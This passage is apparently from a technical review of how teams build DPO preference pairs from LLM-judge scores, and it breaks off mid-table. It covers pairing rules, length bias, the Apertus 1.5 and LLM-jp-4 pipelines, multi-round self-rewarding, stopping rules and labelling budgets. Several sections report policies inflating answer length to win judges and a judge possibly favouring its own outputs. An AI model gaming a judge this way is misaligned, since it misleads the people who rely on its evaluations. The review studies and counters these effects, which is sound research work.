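Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt and the judge scores each of them three times.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | 390 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 260 |
| C | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 | 300 |
| D | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 | 200 |

The next table shows the pairs that each common rule produces from these answers. "A > D" means A is chosen and D is rejected.

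| Rule | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Best against worst | A > D |
| All ranked pairs | A > B, A > C, A > D, B > C, B > D, C > D |
| All pairs at least one point apart | A > C, A > D, B > D, C > D |
| One score per answer (4, 4, 3, 2), ties discarded | A > C, A > D, B > C, B > D, C > D |
| Every match in a knock-out that starts with A–B and C–D | A > B, C > D, A > C |
| All pairs with soft labels | A > B (0.58), A > C (0.73), A > D (0.88), B > C (0.66), B > D (0.84), C > D (0.73) |

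Pairing the best answer with the worst is the most common of these rules in the experiments described so far. It uses the widest gap available, so the judge is less likely to have misordered this pair than any other from the same prompt. Xu and colleagues report that this rule was the strongest of several compared in an earlier study, *ActiveUltraFeedback*. However, it leaves B and C unused, although the team has paid to generate and judge them.

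Keeping all ranked pairs gives six times as much training data from the same judging, but less than six times as much information, because the pairs largely repeat one another. A is the chosen answer in three of them, and D is the rejected answer in three. Some pairs also depend on small score differences. A ranks above B because of a single score of 5, and the two would have tied if that score had been a 4.

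Requiring a minimum score gap removes these fragile pairs. A threshold of one point removes A > B and B > C, and a threshold of two points leaves only A > D. The right threshold depends on the scale and on how much the judge's scores vary. A high threshold also changes which prompts the policy learns from, because it excludes prompts that the policy answers consistently, whether well or badly.

Ties matter most when a team collects only one score per answer. In the example, A and B would both score 4, and discarding ties would remove that pair. If the team instead pairs the best answer with the worst, and the top two answers tie, it can pick one of them at random and still form a pair.

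A knock-out tournament suits pairwise judges because it takes far fewer comparisons than judging every pair. Finding the best of 16 answers takes 15 matches instead of 120. The worst answer must have lost in the first round, so seven more matches among the eight first-round losers are enough to find it. However, how far the other answers get depends on the draw. In the example, A meets B in the first round, so the second-best answer goes out immediately and C reaches the final. A single wrong verdict can also eliminate the best answer.

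Soft labels keep the judge's margin, which the other rules throw away once they have formed a pair. Each pair carries a probability *t* that the chosen answer really is better, and the DPO loss becomes:

$$L = -t \log \sigma(z) - (1-t)\log \sigma(-z), \qquad z = \beta\,(d_c - d_r)$$

With *t* = 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The probabilities in the table are σ applied to the gap between the two average scores, so a one-point gap gives 0.73. That conversion is only a convention, and a team with some human labels should check how often people prefer the higher-scoring answer when the gap is one point.

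The slope of the loss with respect to the policy's implied margin *z* is σ(*z*) − *t*. It reaches zero at *z* = 0.33 for A > B and at *z* = 2 for A > D, so training stops widening each margin at that point. At a β of 0.1, those margins correspond to log-ratio differences of about 3.3 and 20. Ordinary DPO would keep widening both differences without limit, even though the judge could barely separate A from B.

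### When longer answers win

According to Zhou and colleagues, a judge has a length bias if it favours longer answers when their quality is comparable or lower. They distinguish this from ordinary errors, in which the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess an answer. The distinction matters in training because ordinary errors are likely to favour different kinds of answer on different prompts, whereas a length bias favours longer answers across thousands of pairs, and a policy can easily learn to write more.

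The answers of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model to AlpacaEval prompts quickly grew longer, from an average length of 1,092 before the first round of DPO to 1,552 after it and 2,552 after the second (probably in characters, the unit in the Meta-Rewarding study). The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%, but it wasn't corrected for length, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4's own bias towards longer answers. The researchers also compared answers themselves without knowing which model had written them, and they too preferred the later models. This is reassuring, but they used only 50 prompts, and length can also sway people.

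When a team forms the pairs, it can use length to choose between answers with similar scores. Meta-Rewarding does this by treating such answers as equally good. Two scores count as similar if they differ by no more than ρ times the gap between the best and worst scores, where ρ is a setting between 0 and 1. The chosen answer is the shortest of those with scores similar to the best, and the rejected answer is the longest of those with scores similar to the worst.

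In the worked prompt, the scores span 2.0 points. At a ρ of 0.4, the top tier covers scores within 0.8 points of the highest, 4.33, so it contains A and B. B becomes the chosen answer because it is shorter. The bottom tier contains only D, so the pair is now B > D instead of A > D. The chosen answer is now 60 words longer than the rejected one, down from 190.

The researchers varied ρ in the fourth round of their self-rewarding baseline, which had no meta-judge. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval.

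| Setting | Average length | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fourth round | 1,967 | 34.6 | 34.9 |
| ρ = 0 (no length control) | 2,063 | 36.1 | 34.7 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.4 | 35.5 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 1,806 | 32.0 | 35.8 |

Without length control, the ordinary win rate rose by 1.5 points while the length-controlled rate fell slightly, so the round seems to have added little besides length. ρ clearly affects length, but the differences in the last column, about one point, are too small to show which setting gave the best answers. The right value also varies between set-ups. With the meta-judge, the researchers needed a ρ of 0.4 to keep the average length at about 2,000. A cruder filter with a length cut-off of 2,500 lowered both win rates.

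Another option is to leave the pairs alone and change the loss. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, added a term for the difference in length:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_c - d_r) + \alpha\,(\ell_c - \ell_r)\big)$$

Here ℓ is an answer's length in tokens, and the researchers set α to 0.02. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is +2. The loss is then already low at the start of a round, and the pair influences training only about a quarter as strongly as it would under ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the term is −2 and the pair's initial influence is about 1.8 times as strong as under ordinary DPO. The policy still learns from both kinds of pair, but much more from those in which the chosen answer is shorter.

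The reward model Starling-RM-34B served as the judge over three rounds of training a 7-billion-parameter model. The first round left out the length term because the answers were still short.

| Training | Average length | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| Three rounds of DPO | about 5,600 | 57.6 | 45.5 |
| Three rounds with the length term | 2,045 | 50.3 | 50.5 |

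Ordinary DPO won on the uncorrected measure by producing answers almost three times as long, many of them repetitive. With the length term, the two win rates were nearly equal. The Meta-Rewarding researchers had tried the same reward model in place of their own judge and got a lower length-controlled win rate after one round (24.6% compared with 27.9%), which they suspected was due to a length bias. The length-regularized results suggest that a judge with this bias can still be useful if the training corrects for it, although the two studies used different policies and prompts.

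On Arena-Hard, the three-round model scored 20.7 with the length term and 18.1 without it, but a model trained with a single round of ordinary DPO scored 22.1. The length term also penalises answers that are longer for a good reason, such as a proof with all its steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that length and verbosity are not the same and suggest training a reward model to recognise verbosity.

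### When shorter answers win

These remedies are all designed for judges that prefer long answers, but Qian's judge preferred short ones. After the policy was trained on the 240 agreed pairs, its median essay was 75 characters long, although the prompts specified about 300. Meta-Rewarding's rule of choosing the shorter answer in a near-tie would have made this worse. A team should therefore compare the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers before picking a remedy.

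Qian had already limited the length difference within each pair to 100 characters. Tightening the limit to 30 still left the essays much too short, and balancing lengths across the whole dataset did not help either. Qian attributes the short essays to the colloquial style that the judge was rewarding, which tends to be brief. If so, a policy can learn to write shorter essays even from pairs of nearly equal length.

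The repair that worked best was an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - w \cdot \frac{1}{\ell_c}\log p_c$$

DPO alone can lower the probability of the chosen answer as long as the rejected one's falls further. The added term rewards the policy for keeping the chosen answer likely, and the chosen answers were of reasonable length. With *w* at 0.3, the essays recovered their length but lost the improvement in style. With *w* at 0.1, they kept most of both, and the judge preferred them to the original model's essays 77% of the time, in 24 comparisons on eight prompts. The paper reports two different median lengths for this final model, 213 and 156 characters, so it is unclear how much length the essays recovered.

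### Apertus 1.5: four scores from four single digits

Two reports from October 2026 describe their labelling in enough detail for others to repeat it. One is Xu and colleagues' account of Apertus 1.5, which has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The four-score procedure produced training data only for the larger version.

The team began with 259,922 prompts from a public preference dataset and discarded the original answers and labels. Twenty-four models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, each answered every prompt once. The judge was Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model from Alibaba. It received four separate requests for each answer, one for truthfulness, one for helpfulness, one for honesty and one for instruction following.

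For every request, the team turned off the judge's extended reasoning and limited its output to one token, a digit from 1 to 5. They rescaled the probabilities of the five digits to add up to one and calculated the expected score. An answer's final score was the average of its four expected scores. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. Scoring took about 25 million requests to the judge. After removing prompts that overlapped with their tests and pairs that were too long, the team had 245,898 pairs.

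The 24 models differed so much in ability that chosen answers averaged 4.90 and rejected ones 1.13, and 93% of the pairs were at least three points apart. Requiring a minimum gap would have removed almost no pairs. One small model, EuroLLM-1.7B, wrote 38% of the rejected answers. With gaps this large, the order within each pair is very probably right, but many of the pairs may teach the policy only to avoid obviously bad answers.

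The selection of chosen answers is more doubtful. The median chosen answer scored 4.998 out of 5, so several strong answers to the same prompt must often have been nearly tied. Tiny differences in the judge's probabilities then decided which one won, so even a slight bias can have a large effect. The judge was itself one of the 24 models and wrote 21.6% of the chosen answers, more than any other. Qwen3.5-397B had a slightly higher average score than the judge but wrote only 16.2%. Models from the Qwen family made up half of the pool and wrote 76% of the chosen answers. This is probably mostly because the larger Qwen models were good, but the team says it cannot rule out self-preference.

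The team trained on these pairs with a length-normalised version of DPO. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over all its tokens, so long answers can produce larger values than short ones. The normalised version divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. Because of this division, the β of 25 is smaller than it looks, working out at 0.1 per token for a 250-token answer. In tests on an earlier 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, the best normalised setting raised the average benchmark score by 5.5 points, compared with 4.1 for the best setting of ordinary DPO.

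Even with normalisation, training on the pairs raised the 70-billion-parameter model's average answer length from 253 to 501 tokens. The team welcomed this because an earlier stage of reinforcement learning had made the answers too brief.

Both versions of Apertus then went through online DPO, in which the current policy generated new answers for every batch of prompts. The smaller version generated 12 answers per prompt and the larger one eight, and the team again paired the best answer with the worst. A smaller judge, Qwen3.6-27B, now scored only helpfulness, which the team justified on the grounds that the four scores were closely correlated.

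### LLM-jp-4: separate prompts for helpfulness and safety

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese model family whose preference pairs use the policy's own answers from the start. One version has 8 billion parameters, and the other has 32 billion but uses about 4 billion at a time. Each version generated four answers per prompt, and the team built a separate set of pairs for each version. The judge was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which the team could use without restricting the resulting model's licence.

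Most prompts came from the data for the previous training stage. The judge scored the answers for helpfulness with a whole number from 1 to 10, and its instructions were to consider usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. For a separate set of safety-related requests, the judge used a different prompt and scored safety from 1 to 5. Because LLM-jp-4 reasons before it answers, at low, medium or high effort, both judge prompts included instructions to focus on the final answer and not to penalise differences in reasoning length.

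The team paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. If several answers tied for the top score, it picked one of them at random, and if several tied for the bottom score, it picked at most two. For example, scores of 9, 9, 7 and 7 would give two pairs with the same chosen answer and different rejected ones.

A helpfulness pair was kept only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. For safety, the top score had to be above 3 and the gap at least 1. The minimum top score excludes pairs that have a large enough gap but a poor chosen answer. If the best of four answers scores 4 for helpfulness and the worst scores 1, the judge may have ranked them correctly, but the chosen answer is still a poor example to learn from.

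Finally, the team removed every pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. In the worked prompt, A is 1.95 times as long as D, so this filter would discard the pair and leave the prompt with none. Meta-Rewarding's rule would have kept the prompt by substituting B. The filter limits the effect of a length bias but doesn't remove it, because the chosen answer can still be up to 50% longer in every pair.

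This produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller version and 144,131 for the larger one. Safety pairs made up less than 1% of each set. For the smaller version, safety pairs fell from 702 at low reasoning effort to 227 at high effort, perhaps because the four answers differed less in safety when the model reasoned longer.

Keeping the helpfulness and safety scores separate prevents a very helpful but unsafe answer from beating a safe one through a higher average. It also means the judge never weighed helpfulness against safety on the same answer, so a refusal of a harmless request loses points only if that request is among the helpfulness prompts.

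All four answers came from the policy, so the judge could not favour its own answers over another model's, as the Apertus judge could. But the judge, gpt-oss-120b, had written most of the reasoning and final answers that LLM-jp-4 learned to imitate in the previous training stage. If the judge prefers text that resembles its own, it would tend to choose the answer that imitated it most closely, and a two-point gap would not show why it did so.

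## Running several rounds and deciding when to stop

Before sampling answers for another round, a team has to decide which model to train, which model DPO should measure drift from, which prompts to use, and whether to change the judge.

### Choices between rounds

Most teams start each round from the latest model. Yuan and colleagues did this in their self-rewarding experiment, and so did the later studies that found problems with self-judging. Each round then needs only enough pairs to improve on the last. A team could instead retrain the original model on all the pairs collected so far. That would undo the damage from a bad round, but it requires more training and relies partly on answers that the current policy would no longer give.

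Replacing the reference model each round lets the policy move further from the starting model. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the previous round's policy as the new reference, so DPO limited only how far the policy moved in that round. In the ideal case, if the rewards stay the same, three such rounds multiply each answer's probability by e^(3 × reward/β) before rescaling, the same as one round with a third of the β. Keeping the original reference limits the total drift but leaves later rounds less room to improve.

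Chen and colleagues compared using a renewed reference model with keeping the original while training repeatedly on a fixed set of old pairs. After two rounds, a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters had a length-controlled win rate of 22.5% with the renewed reference and 21.0% with the original. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell from 13.4% after one round to 4.6% with the renewed reference and 5.0% with the original after two. For Zephyr, the choice of reference mattered far less than the reuse of old pairs.

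New prompts keep the policy from training on the same requests repeatedly. Yuan and colleagues used a fixed model to generate them, while Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, used the current policy. Chen and colleagues reused one set of prompts in every round, which is simpler and may be unavoidable when a team has few real user requests.

If the judge stays fixed, the team can compare its scores across rounds. Shen and colleagues used PairRM, a small ranking model, because it produced better training data in their tests than either the policy or a larger language model prompted to judge. However, a fixed judge may become less reliable as the policy's answers change. When a policy judges its own answers, training it also changes the judge, for better or worse. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the judge only through its instructions. The judge, GPT-4o, could use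 a web search and a reward model. When a separate check rated a pair too low, the system revised the prompts for both the judge and the policy and tried again.

A team can also replace the judge partway through. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this for mathematics and programming problems in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*. They first marked the policy's solutions against answers from a stronger model, then against the policy's own most common answer. This order worked better than the reverse, probably because the policy's most common answer is more reliable once the policy has improved.

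Retraining a reward model on the policy's answers has another risk, because those answers influence how the next reward model scores. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) splits the policy's effective reward into the current score and this influence on later scores. It proves that ignoring the influence makes the process collapse, and proposes a penalty based on how sensitive the reward model's parameters are to retraining.

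### The self-rewarding experiment

Yuan and colleagues published the best-known multi-round experiment in January 2024. The first model, M1, was Llama 2 70B fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written answers and the judging examples. DPO on M1's 3,964 self-judged pairs produced M2, and DPO on M2's 6,942 pairs produced M3. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but only the last two used preference pairs.

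The table shows the results. AlpacaEval 2 compares each model with GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts. In the head-to-head comparisons, GPT-4 judged pairs of responses to 256 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted conflicting verdicts as ties. The baseline is the same Llama model without the judging examples or any preference training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Wins and losses against the previous model (%) | Wins and losses against the baseline (%) |
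|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.94 | – | 30.5 / 30.9 |
| M2 | 15.38 | 55.5 / 11.7 | 49.2 / 14.5 |
| M3 | 20.44 | 47.7 / 12.5 | 62.5 / 9.8 |

M3 scored higher than Claude 2 (17.19%) and a 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%), although all of these models are weak by current standards. In the blind evaluation on 50 prompts, the majority vote of three researchers ranked M1, M2 and M3 in the same order as GPT-4 did, with the advantage over the baseline growing from M1 to M3.

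These gains depended on the preference pairs. When the researchers instead fine-tuned on 11,254 answers that the model had given full marks, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%.

Yuan and colleagues called their findings preliminary. They had run three iterations in a single setting, had not tested safety, and did not know whether the model could learn to exploit its own judging. They also noted that the answers had grown longer, which might explain part of the gain, and they expected improvement to level off in realistic use.

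The experiment also does not show whether the improving judge contributed anything. M3 had more pairs than M2, fresh answers and an extra round of training, all of which could have helped even if M1 had remained the judge. The researchers did not include a run with M1 as a fixed judge, which would have separated the judge's effect from the others.

### A decline in the third round

Chen and colleagues used a similar self-judging method as a baseline and ran it for longer. They started with two models already trained with DPO on an existing preference dataset. In every round, the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt in a fixed set and scored them using Yuan and colleagues' judge prompt.

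The DICE method needs no written verdicts. It ranks answers by the policy's implicit DPO reward, minus a length penalty. It also mixes some of the original preference data into each round. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and source of scores | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, prompted judge | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |
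| Llama-3-8B, DICE | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Zephyr-7B, prompted judge | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
| Zephyr-7B, DICE | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |

Llama-3 with the prompted judge ended below its starting point. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 20% has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so the rise in round two could be due to chance. The fall of almost five points in round three is less likely to be due to chance, and DICE fell by even more on both models. But each figure comes from one training run, and another run might have declined earlier or later.

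These results do not contradict the self-rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues, which stopped after two rounds of DPO. Chen and colleagues' models had already had one round before their experiment began, so the third round they ran was the models' fourth. Yuan and colleagues also used a model almost nine times as large and first taught it to judge.

### Why later rounds can fail

Chen and colleagues suspected that reusing the prompts had caused the decline, but they did not test this. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used new prompts in each of four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 13.3% after the first round to 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% after the next three. Scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench dipped slightly in the fourth round, but there was no decline like the one in DICE.

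But new prompts alone are not enough. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) divided 21,000 prompts between two rounds, and self-judged training still failed. The team ranked answers by the implied reward, as DICE does, and measured accuracy on five sets of questions with known answers. Llama-2-7B's average accuracy fell from 49.4% before the first round to 48.0% after it and 40.1% after the second. With a prompted judge, performance began to fall in the first round.

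The CREAM experiments point more strongly to wrong labels. When the researchers replaced self-judging with an outside reward model aided by the known answers to the training questions, the same Llama-2 model rose to 58.9% and then 59.4%. The known answers gave the policy new information as well as cleaner labels, so this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of label noise. It still shows that the policy could keep improving on these prompts when the labels were good.

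The self-judged labels also changed a lot between rounds. Llama-3-8B after the first round put only 39% of answer pairs in the same order as it had before that round, while random rankings would have agreed on half. The two versions picked the same best and worst answers out of five for 3% of prompts, compared with 5% expected from random picks.

Another explanation, from the temporal study, is that chosen and rejected answers become too similar. As the policy improves, even its worst answers become fairly good. Over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, the gap between the GPT-4o-mini scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size. Wang and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient approaches zero as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge.

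A vanishing gradient would stall training but not make the model worse. In the same experiment, ordinary self-rewarding kept improving on AlpacaEval while the gap shrank. Shen and colleagues also found that answers from one policy were much more alike than those in a public dataset (similarity 0.86 versus 0.64), yet training on the policy's answers gave better results.

Pairs of similar answers probably do harm because the judge misorders them more often. Suppose the judge's estimate of the score gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the true gap is 0.9 points, the judge orders the pair correctly about 96% of the time. If the gap is 0.1 points, that falls to 58%. DPO still treats every verdict as certain, so training on such close pairs pushes the policy in nearly random directions. A judge with a consistent bias would push it in the same wrong direction each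 time.

Label noise therefore seems the best-supported cause, with shrinking gaps making it worse and reused prompts a plausible contributor. Repeating DICE's third round with new prompts and no other changes would settle the question for that method. This would take only one more round of training, but nobody has done it.

### A theory of self-rewarding

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a more optimistic account. They prove that the influence of a poor starting model can fade exponentially over the rounds. Their reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives to an answer:

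$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Each round trains on pairs of the current policy's answers, with that policy as the reference. If the reward is the log-probability that the current policy gives an answer, the ideal DPO solution is a new policy whose probabilities are proportional to the old ones raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Training therefore makes the model more confident in whatever it already favoured. If β is 0.1, the power is 11, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 2,048 times as likely.

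Fu and colleagues measure the starting model's lack of confidence by κ₀, which is one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer, averaged over prompts. If that probability is 1% for every prompt, κ₀ is 100. They show that a single round can fail badly when κ₀ is large. In the worst case, the share of prompts on which the new model gives its top answer a probability of at most 50% is at least on the order of √(κ₀/*n*).

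The theorem for several rounds rests on four assumptions:

- The class of models in training includes the ideal solution.
- On every prompt and in every round, the most likely answer has a probability of at least *c*.
- The log-probability of that answer exceeds that of the runner-up by at least γ.
- β is small, no more than about 1/√*n*.

After *T* rounds, with high probability:

$$P_x\big[\pi_T(y^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{u + v}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad u = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}, \qquad v = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{r^{\,T-1}}}, \qquad r = 1+\sqrt{nc}$$

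The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer, *y*\*, a probability of 1 − δ or less. The symbol ≲ means the bound holds up to constants and logarithmic factors. In the numerator, *u* does not contain κ₀, and *v* shrinks with every round. For example, with 10,000 pairs per round, a *c* of 0.01 and a κ₀ of 100, *u* is 10, while *v* is 10 after one round, 3.0 after two and 0.9 after three.

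Extra rounds make up for a poor starting model less than they appear to. The constant *c* is the lowest confidence in any round, including round zero, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/*c*. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. A starting model with low confidence still makes the first term large.

The assumption about *c* is also hard to meet for long answers. In Shen and colleagues' data, chosen answers written by a Mistral model had an average log-probability of −107.8, or a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷. The most likely answer must be more probable than a typical one, but it could still be so improbable that the bound is far above 1 and therefore uninformative. The theory fits short answers much better, such as the final number in a mathematics problem.

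Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the model's confidence, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer still fully satisfies it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself and do not fit it to any outside preference.

A prompted judge reads the finished answer and can prefer one the policy was unlikely to produce, so its verdicts need not reinforce what the policy already favours. This means it may correct the policy, but also that the proof does not cover it. Fu and colleagues cite the self-rewarding results as consistent with their theory because the gains came early, but that experiment used a prompted judge and was too short to show a plateau.

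Jiao and colleagues' use of majority answers is the method closest to the theory, as it also rewards the policy for the answer it gives most often. This should help when that answer is usually right and entrench the error when it is not.

### Remedies for late decline

CREAM reduces the effect of unstable labels on the policy. In each round, the current model and the previous one both rank five answers to every prompt. The consistency rate *C* is the share of answer pairs that the two models order the same way, averaged over all prompts. CREAM then uses *C* as the soft label for every pair.

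| Average accuracy (%) | Before round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary self-rewarding | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary self-rewarding | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, CREAM | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 |

CREAM prevented the collapse of Llama-2, though it barely improved on the starting model. Much of the benefit came from softening the labels, since a hand-picked constant *C* reached 50.0% on Llama-2 and 81.3% on Llama-3. Agreement between two versions of a model also cannot reveal an error that both share. The method is still attractive because it needs no outside judge and little extra computation.

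The temporal method instead widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The current policy and the original fine-tuned model each write seven answers per prompt, and the current policy scores them all. The chosen answer is the current policy's highest-scoring one, and the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring one from either model. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers per prompt. The best of these replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher. The researchers then discard the future model and train the current policy on the improved pairs.

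After two rounds of temporal self-rewarding, Llama-3.1-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.9%, compared with 19.9% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The researchers treat the two runs as equal computation because each temporal round trains two models. Most of the gain came from the old rejected answers. Four rounds without the future model reached 25.7%, so a team could leave out that more complicated half of the method and lose little.

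The benefit was smaller for Llama-3.1-70B, where the win rate was 38.7%, compared with 35.6% for ordinary self-rewarding. The paper also reports the best round for each method, chosen by its scores on the same benchmarks. Rejected answers from the original model should become less useful over many rounds, because the policy will eventually stop making those mistakes.

A better judge is the more direct remedy. In the temporal study, Wang and colleagues replaced self-judging with an outside judge of 13 billion parameters, and both ordinary self-rewarding and their own method improved significantly. A 6-billion-parameter version of the judge did about as well as self-judging. Mixing in old preference data seems less dependable, since DICE did this and still declined in its third round.

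### A stopping rule

A team needs to test each round on prompts never used for training, with an evaluator other than the training judge. Within each round, Yuan and colleagues saved the model every 200 steps and used Claude 2 to compare each saved version's answers with the previous version's on 253 held-out prompts. Jiao and colleagues also set aside 2,000 mathematics problems and 500 programming problems for validation. A team can use the same kind of check to decide whether to run another round.

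Before starting, the team should set aside about 500 prompts that resemble real use, and a separate test set to use only once, at the end. After each round, the evaluator compares the new model's responses with those of the best model so far, showing each pair in both orders and correcting for length. If ties count as half a win, the standard error of the win rate is at most 2.2 percentage points. A reasonable rule is to accept the new model only if it wins at least 54.5% of the time, which is about two standard errors above 50%.

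If a round fails this test, the team should return to the best model and try once more with new prompts or better labels. After two failures in a row, it should stop and keep the best model, not the latest one. The second attempt keeps one unlucky comparison from ending training, and the limit on attempts reduces the chance that a model passes by luck.

M3 would have passed easily, scoring 67.6% against M2 with ties counted as half. Chen and colleagues' Llama-3 run with the prompted judge would probably have failed in its second and third rounds. The team would have kept the first-round model, which scored 1.5 points below the peak but 3.4 points above the final model.

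The team also has to choose its main measure in advance, because scores on different benchmarks can peak in different rounds. In the temporal study, ordinary self-rewarding did best on AlpacaEval after four rounds but on Arena-Hard after three. Shen and colleagues picked the round with the highest Arena-Hard win rate and reported that win rate, which tends to overstate the result. Chen and colleagues were more careful in choosing how much old data to mix in. They selected the amount on one benchmark and checked it on the other, then swapped the two, and the same amount was best both times.

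The team can look for warning signs before training on the new pairs. It can have an outside model score them to see whether the gap between chosen and rejected responses has shrunk, and it can check how often successive judges agree. A warning sign from either check is a reason to inspect a sample of the labels by hand, but not enough on its own to stop, since ordinary self-rewarding kept improving on AlpacaEval with a much smaller gap.

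Finally, the rule should include a few tasks with checkable answers and a limit on how far the model's scores on them may fall, because win rates may not reveal a loss of accuracy. M3's AlpacaEval win rate was twice M1's, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 57.7%, down from 60.3% for M1.

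## How much data to annotate in each round

The labelling cost of a round depends on how many answers the policy generates for each prompt and how many of the possible pairs the judge labels. Over several rounds, it also depends on how the team divides its total budget. Papers often call all of these "data", which makes savings hard to compare. For example, a team that trains on 30% of its data may still have paid to generate and judge all of it.

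### What one round costs

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts. The round then has 80,000 answers and, at 28 pairs per prompt, 280,000 possible pairs. The table gives the number of judge calls under four plans.

| Plan | Items judged | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all 28 pairs per prompt in both orders | 280,000 pairs | 560,000 |
| Score each answer three times | 80,000 answers | 240,000 |
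| Compare one selected pair per prompt in both orders | 10,000 pairs | 20,000 |
| Do the same for only half of the prompts | 5,000 pairs | 10,000 |

The last plan's annotation share is 50% if the candidates are the selected pairs, one per prompt, and 1.8% if they are all possible pairs.

At one cent per call, the most expensive plan costs $5,600 and the cheapest $100. Even the most expensive plan may be affordable if the judge is a small ranking model. Careful selection matters much more if people provide some of the labels. None of these plans reduces the cost of writing the 80,000 answers, and the cheapest leaves 70,000 of them unjudged.

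### Selecting pairs before the judge labels them

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy's own probabilities can be used to identify which pairs are worth labelling. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, then ran a first round of DPO on the same examples. PairRM labelled all later pairs and served as the gold judge, and GPT-4 provided a second evaluation.

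For each unlabelled pair, the researchers calculated the policy's implied margin, which is the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. They used only the size of the margin because neither answer had yet been marked as chosen. A small margin means training has not given the policy a clear preference between the two answers.

In a single round with 20,000 prompts and eight answers each, the researchers picked one pair per prompt: the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest, or the first two answers, which amounts to a random pair. In a separate test, they formed random pairs and kept those with the smallest or largest margins across all prompts. In both tests, smallest-margin pairs gave better policies than random ones, and random pairs gave better policies than largest-margin ones. Generating eight answers per prompt instead of two therefore helped only when the researchers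 picked the smallest-margin pair.

More labels did not always help. The win rate fell when the researchers added the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000, but rose when they added the 5,000 pairs with the smallest margins to the rest.

The likely reason is that labels on small-margin pairs give the policy more new information. PairRM agreed with the policy's implied ranking on 54% to 55% of the smallest-margin pairs, which is close to chance, and on 61% to 63% of the largest-margin pairs. The difference is modest, though, and PairRM still disagreed with the policy on more than a third of the pairs where the policy's preference was strongest.

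The researchers then ran three rounds with 10,000 new prompts in each. They picked the smallest-margin pair for every prompt and labelled the 5,000 of those pairs with the smallest margins each round. The policy improved in all three rounds. With random pairs from a random half of the prompts, it improved at first but eventually declined. A single round on all 30,000 prompts did worse than three rounds with selection. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the selection across prompts, but the three-round policy also learned from fresher answers, which could explain it just as well.

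When a team replaces the reference model at the start of each round, the policy and the reference are identical, so every implied margin is zero and cannot be used for ranking. Yang and colleagues avoided this by keeping their original fine-tuned model as the reference throughout. A team that renews its reference can still calculate margins against an older model, only for selection.

### Dividing the budget between rounds

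Yang and colleagues also compared three ways of dividing the same total over three rounds, always using the smallest margins. The table gives the final win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Schedule | Prompts per round | Labelled pairs per round | GPT-4 (%) | PairRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
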